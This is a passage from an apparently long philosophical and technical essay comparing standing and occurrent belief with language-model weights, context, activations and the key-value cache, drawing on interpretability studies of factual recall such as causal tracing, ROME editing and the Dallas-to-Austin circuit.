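# Standing and occurrent belief as a model for weights and context in language models

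## Stored and active belief, and what a language model has in their place

Philosophers of mind distinguish standing beliefs, which a person has while not thinking of them, from occurrent beliefs, which are active in the person's mind at a given moment. Psychologists draw a related distinction between long-term memory and working memory. Several authors have applied one or the other distinction to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the usual version, a model's weights, the numbers set by training, correspond to standing beliefs, and whatever the model reads or computes during a particular conversation corresponds to occurrent ones. What a model reads and what it computes are different things, and it matters a good deal which one an author means.

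### Standing, occurrent and tacit belief

In the philosophers' sense, to believe something is to take it to be true, which requires neither conviction nor reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Adults believe a vast number of such things but can attend to only a few at once, so most of their beliefs at any moment are standing ones. In another of the entry's examples, a man named Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has an occurrent belief, or judgment, when the thought comes to the front of his mind. The rest of the time he has a standing belief, in the same way that salt in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water.

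Many philosophers think of standing beliefs as representations stored in memory. Harry's memory, for example, holds a representation with the content "plaid ties are hideous". When he retrieves it to reason or plan, he believes it occurrently; when he moves to the next topic, the occurrent belief ends and the stored representation stays. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes retrieval as bringing the content into working memory, and adds that some standing beliefs are easier to reach than others and that different prompts bring them up differently. Not everyone accepts this account. If a belief is just a pattern of dispositions, there may strictly be no occurrent beliefs. A person's judgments can also differ from their standing beliefs. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but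 are disposed to act as if they were not.

Two states resemble standing belief but are weaker. Someone who knows that there are eight planets would agree at once that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. A mind is unlikely to store each of these separately, so philosophers usually class them as tacit beliefs, which a person would assent to because they follow easily from what she already believes. Ease is a matter of degree, so tacit belief has no sharp boundary. A disposition to believe is weaker still. A person who has never looked into the next room is ready to form a belief about how many chairs it contains, but nobody would say that she had the belief before she looked. (Some philosophers also use "dispositional" for tacit belief, an ambiguity that "standing" avoids.) These distinctions will matter for language models because a model answers almost any question, and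 a ready answer could reflect a stored belief, a tacit one, or something the model put together on the spot.

Long-term memory durably stores what a person has learned, such as the name of a childhood street or how to ride a bicycle. Working memory holds the few items a person is actively keeping in mind and using, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Psychologists disagree about whether working memory is a separate store or just the active part of long-term memory. On either view, the distinction between long-term and working memory only partly matches the one between standing and occurrent belief. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is in long-term memory but is not obviously a belief. A person can also hold a claim in working memory without believing it, for example while checking it for errors.

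### Weights, context, activations and the cache

Most current language models are transformers or close relatives. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain the design in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with the prompt "The cat sat on the". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first the vector for "sat" carries information about that token alone. It then passes through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "sat" may come to encode that "cat" is its subject. A small network then transforms the result. The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token, such as "mat" or "aardvark". This whole run is called a forward pass. To produce a longer text, the software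 picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again.

The vectors in this description are activations: the model computes them from one particular input. The fixed numbers that do the transforming are weights. Attention shows how closely the two work together. For the token at position $t$, each attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) computes

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}$$

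Here the query $q_t$, the keys $k_s$ and the values $v_s$ are the tokens' current vectors multiplied by three matrices of weights, and $d$ is the length of a key. $\alpha_{ts}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and the shares add up to one. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the software saves them in the key-value cache instead of computing them again.

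| | What writes it | How long it lasts | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training, which adjusts them in small steps to improve the model's output | Until someone trains or edits the model again | Every forward pass, whatever the input |
| Context | The user, the developer, any connected tools, and the model's own output | Until the conversation ends or the software cuts old text | The forward pass, which turns each token into a vector |
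| Activations | The forward pass | Mostly one forward pass | Later layers in the same pass; also researchers' probes, small classifiers that read a property from them |
| Key-value cache | The forward pass, which adds a key and a value per token for the attention in each layer | As long as the software keeps it, usually while the conversation is in progress | Attention at later tokens |

The key-value cache is hard to classify as stored or active because it consists of activations but outlasts the pass that produced them. The weights and the context determine its contents, so if an engineer deletes it, running the same text through the same weights produces the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences.

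### The comparison as its authors state it

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to work out what an AI system believes, wants and supposes, as well as which concepts are active in it. Knowing that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active does not tell anyone whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". In two parenthetical remarks, he links two kinds of attitude to parts of a neural network. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given time, such as actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia, and the activations would encode them. Dispositional attitudes are typically inactive but can become active, such as his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he has even when asleep, and the weights would encode them. He prefers the word "judgment" for the active state.

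Chalmers gives no argument for this placement, and he introduces the distinction with "roughly speaking". The distinction is useful for the thought log he would like to build, a running list of a system's attitudes. He notes that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p-or-q* for every *q*, so a complete log would never end. One remedy he suggests is to log only occurrent attitudes. If his placement is right, that would mean reading the activations but not the weights.

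Goldstein and Levinstein had made the same assignment a year earlier, in footnote 14 of their preprint. They put dispositional representations in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations that arise in response to prompts. They were answering an objection based on Grace Helton's view that a state one cannot revise is not a belief. The published version, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), keeps the passage word for word as part of footnote 18.

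Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a model might have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones. Its weights would then hold "representations" that can guide action and inference but are not beliefs. Chalmers, in his parentheses, treats the inactive states as attitudes in their own right. The two papers use the same labels for the same parts of a model, but on Goldstein and Levinstein's account a model may have nothing that corresponds to a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital.

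The 2026 version adds a passage on agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as code editors. Goldstein and Levinstein object there that each session starts from a blank slate, so no enduring set of beliefs builds up across interactions. The slate is blank only with respect to earlier sessions, since the weights are the same every time. The passage is in slight tension with the footnote, because here they look for lasting belief in what an agent carries from one session to the next, while in the footnote they look for lasting representation in what training left behind.

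### Present in the context, active in the computation

The version that borrows from psychology instead distinguishes vague recollection from working memory. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, called the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text, like the memory of something read a year ago. He compared the context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once), together with the key-value cache, to working memory. His evidence comes from everyday use, where a model's answers about a book are roughly correct but get much better when it is given the full chapter.

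The host, Dwarkesh Patel, offered numbers for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Its weights amount to about 0.07 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, while its cache grows by 320 kilobytes for each token of context, a 35-million-fold difference. That ratio compares storage sizes and overstates the gap in information. The model computes the cached numbers from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the text than the text itself does. Karpathy's observation about the book chapter does not depend on the ratio.

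Chalmers contrasts weights with activations, as do Goldstein and Levinstein, while Karpathy contrasts weights with context. It is easy to confuse the two contrasts because context and activations come and go together when a short question gets a short answer, though not in a longer conversation.

Suppose a model can answer from its training that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A user tells it at the start of a conversation that the capital has moved to Melbourne, then spends an hour asking for help with a spreadsheet. While the model works out a formula, the sentence about Melbourne is still in the context, and its keys and values are still in the cache. But the attention shares $\alpha_{ts}$ that the sentence receives may be close to zero, and the activations that produce the next token need not carry any information about capitals. If context is the counterpart of working memory and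 activations are the counterpart of occurrent belief, the sentence can stay in working memory for the whole hour without being an occurrent belief. In that case, it behaves more like a standing belief, though a short-lived one.

Information can also be active without appearing in the context. A different user starts a new conversation and asks for the capital of Australia. The word "Canberra" is nowhere in the context, but the activations at the end of the question must already favour it, because the model computes the next-token probabilities from them.

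The cache makes Chalmers's wording ambiguous. If "activations" is the criterion, the information about Melbourne counts as occurrent throughout the hour, because cached keys and values are activations. But if the criterion is "active at a given time", information waiting in the cache to be retrieved is not occurrent. The second reading is closer to what philosophers mean, since they typically picture a standing belief as an item waiting to be retrieved. On that reading, the cache belongs with storage.

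Researchers who test belief in language models have also had to choose. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treats belief formation as the updating of internal representations while a model generates text within a single context, but grants that one could also locate it in training. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask instead who the believer is. Candidates include the base model and an instance, which is the base model plus a particular stretch of text in its context. If these are different believers, the base model can believe that Australia's capital is Canberra while the instance in the spreadsheet conversation believes it is Melbourne, and they contradict themselves no more than two people who disagree. Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning, branched the run, and compared the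 beliefs they elicited along a common branch. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on. Smolin and Wilder take this as a reason to attribute beliefs, in some circumstances, to the instance rather than the base model.

### What the comparison has to predict

So far, saying that the weights "hold" Canberra is only a claim about information. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people may be able to learn the capital of France from a model simply because the information is somewhere inside it, even if the model's internal states are not states of knowledge. To show that the stored information amounts to belief, the comparison with standing belief has to predict something.

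Smolin and Wilder show what a demanding prediction looks like. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments) and asked models for 16 outputs per case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then supposed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$ their formula is

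$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so that more belief makes the decision steadily more likely, or steadily less. They estimated $z$ from some of the outputs and predicted the others. For highly capable models the predictions put the true outcomes in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons; weaker models did much worse. That is decent evidence that talk of belief predicts what strong models do, at least in problems with a yes-or-no unknown. It leaves open where the belief is. Each case put its particulars in the context, while general knowledge about kidneys or bluffing had to come from the weights, and $z$ mixes the two.

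The comparison between minds and language models adds a claim about where beliefs are located, so it needs tests of location. Functionalist theories define a belief by its causes and effects, which suggests testing recall, inference, persistence and revision.

If a model's stored information that Canberra is Australia's capital is like a standing belief, the model should be able to use it whether it is asked for the capital directly, asked in another language, or needs the fact in passing for a travel plan. Some unevenness is fine, since human recall is uneven too. If the model has accepted the news that Melbourne is now the capital, it should draw the consequences, saying that a new ambassador would go to Melbourne but that the Sydney Opera House is still in Sydney. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) set this standard early, requiring that a change in one belief change the beliefs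 it entails and leave unrelated ones alone.

Persistence is a weaker test of the comparison than it seems. The comparison predicts that the model will answer Canberra again in the next conversation, not Melbourne, but anyone who knows that chatting with a model doesn't change its weights would predict the same. A correct prediction here therefore doesn't support describing the model in terms of belief. The comparison has to be tested on recall, inference and revision, where a description of the machinery doesn't settle the outcome.

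*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that how a language model revises an estimate can depend on how it reached that estimate, which should worry anyone who identifies a belief with the answer a model would give now. The experiments gave new evidence to nine open-weight models after they had reached the same estimate of a rate by different routes. These included observing outcomes, being told the rate, and steering, in which a researcher writes a chosen vector into the activations. In two models with 8 billion weights, sixteen observations undid a steered estimate, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a model with a hybrid form of attention, the steered estimate persisted. The effect of evidence on a stated rate depended on the question asked. Under one question no evidence changed the estimate, while under another with the same correct Bayesian answer,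 the stated rate counted for as much as 54 observations.

These experiments concerned rates, but the lesson also applies to capitals. One model may say that Australia's capital is Melbourne because a user told it so, and another because a researcher steered its activations. The two models give the same answer, but their answers may differ once someone pastes in a government page that names Canberra.

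## How a fact in the weights becomes active

A language model that has learned the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a high probability as the next token after "The capital of Australia is". The word is not in the prompt, so the weights have to supply it during the forward pass. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that two older models did this in three steps.

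Applied to Australia, their account begins in the early layers, where the feed-forward networks (the small networks that transform each token's vector after attention) add information about Australia to the vector at "Australia". This information might include Sydney, kangaroos and Canberra. Geva and colleagues call this step enrichment. Attention then carries the relation, here "capital of", to the last token, "is". In later layers, attention heads at "is" extract "Canberra" from the enriched vector at "Australia" and add the result to the vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

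A token's vector cannot draw on later tokens, so in a sentence that begins "Australia has its capital in", the vector at "Australia" is enriched without information from the word "capital". Enrichment is therefore not a search for the capital. In "The capital of Australia is", the word "capital" comes earlier and could influence the enrichment. But Geva and colleagues found that the relation reached the last token before the information about the subject did, whichever came first in the sentence.

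### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

About two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a memory made of pairs. Leaving out constant terms, the layer turns a token's vector $x$ into

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

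The key $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first weight matrix, and the value $v_i$ is the matching row of the second. The product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key. The function $f$ turns that match into a coefficient, which sets how much of $v_i$ the layer writes into its output. (These keys and values are weights and share only their names with those in the key-value cache.)

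Suppose a layer has only two pairs and $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $x=(1,1)$, $k_1=(1,1)$ and $k_2=(1,-1)$. Then $x\cdot k_1=1+1=2$ and $x\cdot k_2=1-1=0$, so the coefficients are 2 and 0 and the layer outputs $2v_1$. The value $v_2$ is still in the weights but adds nothing to the output. If the input changes to $(2,1)$, the coefficients become 3 and 1 and the output is $3v_1+v_2$. Now $v_2$ is active too, though more weakly than $v_1$.

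To find out what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 pairs in each layer. They sampled 160 keys and looked up the 25 pieces of training text that gave each key its highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. The students saw only the text that activated each key most strongly, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a key does when its coefficient is small.

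The results for values make it unlikely that facts are generally stored in single pairs, such as one with a key for "capital of Australia" and a value for "Canberra". In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word in its key's top training example about 3.5 per cent of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004 per cent) but still rare. In the lower layers, the agreement was close to zero. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of examples the top-ranked word of the layer's combined output differed from that of every individual pair. A layer therefore usually combines many pairs to produce its output, and a fact may well depend on many of them too.

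Researchers still interpret feed-forward layers this way. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and compares the key-value pairs with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into recognisable parts. It finds the pairs nearly as easy to interpret.

### Following a fact through the layers

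The 2020 experiments matched keys to text but did not test which parts of a model matter when it recalls a particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a test for this, causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, a model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" at the start, so that the model mostly loses track of what the sentence is about. The last run has the same noise, except that they reset one activation to its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information that mattered. They measured its indirect effect as

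$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}(o)-P_*(o)$$

where $o$ is the correct answer, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}(o)$ its probability once the activation $h$ has its clean value back.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

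Meng and colleagues also held the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values while restoring a vector. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had little effect, which suggests that those vectors act through the feed-forward layers above them. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

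The 2023 work of Geva and colleagues supports the first half of this and complicates the second. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion weights) on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly. They cut connections instead of restoring activations. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Stopping it from attending to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They base their claim that the relation reaches the last token before the subject's information on this difference in layers.

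To examine enrichment, they converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words and took the top 50. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's ranking included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Little of it was present in the input vectors for the subject's name, whose average gave a share of only about 4 per cent in GPT-2. Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token cut the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30 per cent. Converting a middle-layer vector into words is only an approximation, and it is less accurate in early layers, but the switching-off experiment makes it unlikely that the conversion explains the whole trend.

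For extraction, they checked whether the update that attention wrote at the last token had the final answer as its top word. In GPT-2 this happened in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward updates. Before extraction, the answer's average rank at the subject was about 1,000, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. A few very low ranks can skew this average, so the typical answer may have ranked higher. If Canberra behaves like these answers, it is already somewhat active at "Australia", along with many other things, and attention at "is" selects it.

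For 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. Attention therefore stores some facts as well as moving information between tokens, contrary to the simple picture in which only feed-forward layers store them.

The share of facts stored in attention seems to depend on the model's design. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers matter most for recall in GPT-type models, but that attention matters more in models built like Alibaba's Qwen. Both arrangements can work in theory. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs small transformers in which the subject's vector holds the answers to every question about that subject. In one construction a feed-forward network selects the right answer,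 and in another attention does, with one head for each relation. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the feed-forward version needs a vector of length at most $6R\log N+1$, which grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects when $R$ is fixed. These proofs show what a transformer could do, and a trained model may do something else.

### Why locating a fact does not say where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used their traces to choose where to change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, alters one feed-forward matrix so that the key for a subject, say the Space Needle, produces a value that leads to a new answer, such as Paris. The method worked well, and one could take its success as confirmation that the traces had found where the fact was stored.

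Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing finds the right layer to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to each layer and how well ROME could plant a false answer there. If tracing finds the right layer, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

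ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which may have left tracing very little to explain. They also used other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, although there was room for it to add much more. The relation was clearest when they made the editing task imitate causal tracing by adding the same noise to the subject, but even then tracing helped only a little.

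Hase and colleagues suggest that each layer adds to a running vector, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues admit that the idea is hard to reconcile with evidence that reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it. They tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models could differ.

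Causal tracing restores activations, whereas editing changes weights, and this difference is important for the comparison with belief. Tracing shows where information about Seattle is during a forward pass, which at best locates the active counterpart of the stored fact. In GPT-J, tracing did not predict where an edit would work. If a standing belief were an item kept in one place and activated by recall, we would expect the trace to lead back to that place. Even accurate tracing of where information is active therefore does not show where it is stored.

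### Dallas, Texas, Austin

More recent work tries to trace the steps behind a particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have recalled that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

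Neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained 30 million "features" to stand in for the model's feed-forward neurons. Many of these features match a recognisable concept. The team then traced which features had contributed to the answer and grouped similar ones. One path in the resulting graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. Another ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both routes at once.

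The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it continue with something that was not a capital. The most informative test used features for California, identified from a second prompt about Oakland. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The original answer therefore depended on Texas, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. This is good evidence that the model activated one stored fact in the course of retrieving another.

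The published cases do not show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say that these cases are successes and that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also took attention patterns as given, so it could not explain why a head attended to one token and not another, which is a large gap in an account of recall. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

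Other researchers have since found the Texas step in open models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces 50 questions of this kind through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a replacement model, and identifies individual neurons involved in the Texas step and in naming a capital. A neuron's activation is roughly the coefficient $f(x\cdot k_i)$ in the key-value formula, which connects these circuits to the memory pairs of the 2020 paper.

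*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automated procedure found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of the questions. Setting that group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely. This was true even for questions the model had got wrong at first, so an intermediate fact can be active, but not strongly enough to produce the answer.

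The Dallas question also activates facts that aren't needed to answer it. *ADAG* (2026) shows many weakly active groups of neurons in Llama's circuit for the question that are labeled with other states and their capitals. These groups hardly affect the model's output.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, looked more closely at when and where the intermediate fact has its effect in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model. They used "lenses" to read words from the vectors in each layer. The simplest, the logit lens, treats a middle-layer vector as if it were the final one. The Jacobian lens first adjusts for what later layers usually do with such a vector. With this lens, "Texas" was among the top five words at the "Dallas" token from layer 6. "Texas" appeared at the last token of the prompt in layer 23, and "Austin" appeared there in layer 26.

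The researchers then edited these vectors. Replacing the part that read as "Texas" with "California" at the "Dallas" token changed the answer to "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of US cities, such edits produced the new state's capital 92 per cent of the time. Replacing the city instead worked only 65 per cent of the time, so the state influenced the answer more than the city's name did. "Texas" was also plainly readable at the last token, but swapping the state there gave the new capital in at most 8 per cent of pairs. In the Dallas case, the model answered "California". Reading the vectors without editing them would have suggested that both copies of "Texas" helped the model find the capital.

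For cities outside the United States, the lens was misleading in another way. The capital usually became readable at the last token no later than the country did, which suggested a memorised link from city to capital. Yet replacing the country at the city token redirected the answer in 98 per cent of pairs, so the country seems to matter even there. All these tests used questions that the model had answered correctly, which were only 25 of 46 for US cities and 30 of 51 for the rest. In most of its errors, the model got only as far as the state or country and failed to combine two stored facts.

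Zahedi and colleagues also found the layer at which the subject's vector stops affecting recall of a single fact. They gave the model a few examples of countries and their capitals, followed by "Russia", and replaced the vector at "Russia" with one computed for "Japan". This changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but had no effect from layer 22 on, because the information needed for the answer had already moved to later tokens. This fits the extraction step that Geva and colleagues found in much older models.

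They also asked the model for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands, and told it to think step by step. From layer 25 onward, "Canberra" was the top word at the question mark, before the model had written "Australia" or any other part of its reasoning. They did not edit the vector from which they read "Canberra", so it may have played no part in the model's answer.

### What is dormant in a model

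These experiments support an important part of the comparison with standing belief. Most of what a model has stored contributes little at any given moment, and a cue changes which part contributes. In the 16-layer Wikipedia model, a typical input gave 10 to 50 per cent of the pairs in a layer a coefficient above zero, and the others added nothing. Activation also varies in strength. In Llama, the groups for other states' capitals were active but too weak to matter. People's standing beliefs likewise differ in how easily a given prompt brings them to mind.

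A person can attend to only a few beliefs at once, whereas 10 to 50 per cent of that model's 65,536 pairs, or about 6,500 to 33,000, are active for a single token, in the sense of having a non-zero coefficient. A pair is not a belief, so this does not show that the model has thousands of occurrent beliefs per word. But it does mean that being active in this sense is far too weak a standard for calling something occurrent.

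A more serious difficulty concerns what it is that lies dormant. In the toy layer above, $v_2$ looks like an item waiting for recall. But to arrive at a coefficient of zero, the model had to multiply the input by $k_2$, so half of the "inactive" pair was in use. In a dense model, one that sends every token through all of its layers' weights, this is true of every key in every pass. What was at zero was the coefficient, which is an activation. No part of the store was switched off. Many models also use a smoother function than ReLU, with which most coefficients are small and few are exactly zero. (In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token through only some of the feed-forward networks, so there some weights really do sit idle for that token.)

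This is compatible with Chalmers's placement of the two kinds of attitude, but it counts against the idea that a single thing passes from dormant to active. When a model recalls Canberra, the forward pass adds scaled copies of stored values to a vector and leaves the weights unchanged. The philosophers' example of salt is a better comparison than an item fetched from storage, because salt has the structure that makes it soluble whether or not anyone puts it in water.

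The weights also contain much that we would not call belief. In layer 15 of the Wikipedia model, Geva and colleagues found a pair whose value favours the word "part". "Part" was the next word in 92 per cent of the 50 texts that triggered the pair's key most strongly, as in "owing in large part". The model stores this pattern of phrasing in the same format as anything it has learned about Australia. Other keys respond to any text that ends in "press", whether the sentence is about newspapers or about buttons in a video game. When a single pair's prediction matched its layer's overall prediction, the predicted word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60 per cent of cases.

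Because the weights hold skills as well as facts, they are more like long-term memory than a collection of standing beliefs. Anyone who says that a model's standing beliefs are in its weights still needs a way to tell them apart from everything else stored there. Knowing which matrix holds a piece of information does not show whether it is a belief, because the same matrices hold grammar, stock phrases and facts such as the capital of Australia.

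## Whether the weights hold beliefs or only the means to form them

A capable language model will answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, that Canberra is not in France, and that 37 × 48 is 1776. All of these answers depend on the weights. A person who gave them would probably have remembered the capital, seen at once that Canberra isn't in France, and worked out the product. If the model's answers differ in the same way, some may come from standing beliefs while others show only that the model can form a belief when prompted.

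In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs (called standing beliefs here) from dispositions to believe. Someone with either will say yes when asked, so her answer alone does not show which she had. They differ in whether she retrieved a belief she already held or formed it when asked.

The best example of retrieval is a language model answering "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The model can't work out a capital from other facts by applying a rule, so it must have learned this one from text. The recall experiments suggest that the forward pass adds stored information at the word "Australia" and then extracts the answer from it.

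A person can work out 37 × 48 by multiplying 37 by 50 to get 1850, then subtracting 37 × 2 to get 1776. Her method also covers products that nobody has written down, and it would be odd to say that she believed all of them beforehand. A model might use a method too, or it might have memorised this product. We can't tell which from one correct answer, but we could by testing it on a few hundred other products, because a model that had memorised scattered examples would fail on most of them.

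"Canberra is not in France" falls between these cases. The model needs to have stored that Canberra is in Australia, but it can infer the rest with very little further computation. Many philosophers would call this a tacit belief. On Audi's stricter view, someone who has never considered the matter has only a disposition to believe it. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "belief", but it also depends on how much computation the model needs to get from what it has stored to its answer, which we can investigate.

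### Every *p-or-q*

The amount of work needed to form a belief matters because of the *p-or-q* problem that Chalmers raised for his thought log. A model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia would also believe that Canberra is the capital or the moon is square, that Canberra is the capital or seven is even, and so on endlessly. To avoid this, Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments, only the most significant attitudes, or only those that meet some search criterion.

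The problem is more serious when describing what the weights hold. If every consequence of a stored fact counts as a standing belief, the weights hold infinitely many beliefs. They may even hold every possible belief, since a model trained on a large part of the internet has surely picked up some contradictions, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every proposition.

In an online discussion of Chalmers's paper, one critic traced the problem to his definition of a dispositional attitude, which requires only that the attitude can become active and doesn't limit the amount or kind of computation involved. The critic imagined a network that stores *p* but not *p-or-q*. When asked about *p-or-q*, it looks up *p* and then applies a general circuit for "or". Another network might store *p-or-q* separately and look it up directly. Chalmers's log would list *p-or-q* as a belief of both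 networks.

The two networks would behave differently if a researcher changed the stored capital from Canberra to Melbourne in each and then asked whether the capital is either Canberra or Perth. The network that derives its answer would output "no", but the other might still output "yes" because the edit left its separate entry unchanged. The researcher could not have predicted this difference from a log that lists the same belief for both networks.

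One could repair the definition by saying that a system believes only what it can activate within a set amount of computation. In a transformer, a single forward pass is a natural unit for this limit, since the fixed number of layers restricts how many steps can happen in sequence. "Canberra is not in France" would probably fall within the limit, but the answer to a long multiplication that the model has to write out would not.

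The critic considered a limit of this kind and was unenthusiastic, because whoever sets the limit can choose it to suit their purpose, and to apply it they must already know what computation each answer requires. By then they have a description of the circuits, which distinguishes the two networks without the word "belief". Another participant granted much of this but replied that it is unclear how to get from circuits to the statements people care about, such as whether a system is scheming against them. That seems a fair reply, though it supports the project more than the definition. The limit also has the odd consequence that adding layers to a model could give it new beliefs without its learning any new facts, just because it could complete more steps per pass.

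### Combining two stored facts

Researchers have studied how much a model can derive in a single pass by using two-hop questions, which require one stored fact to find another. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this one, a model has to get from the song to Stevie Wonder and from him to his mother, without writing anything in between.

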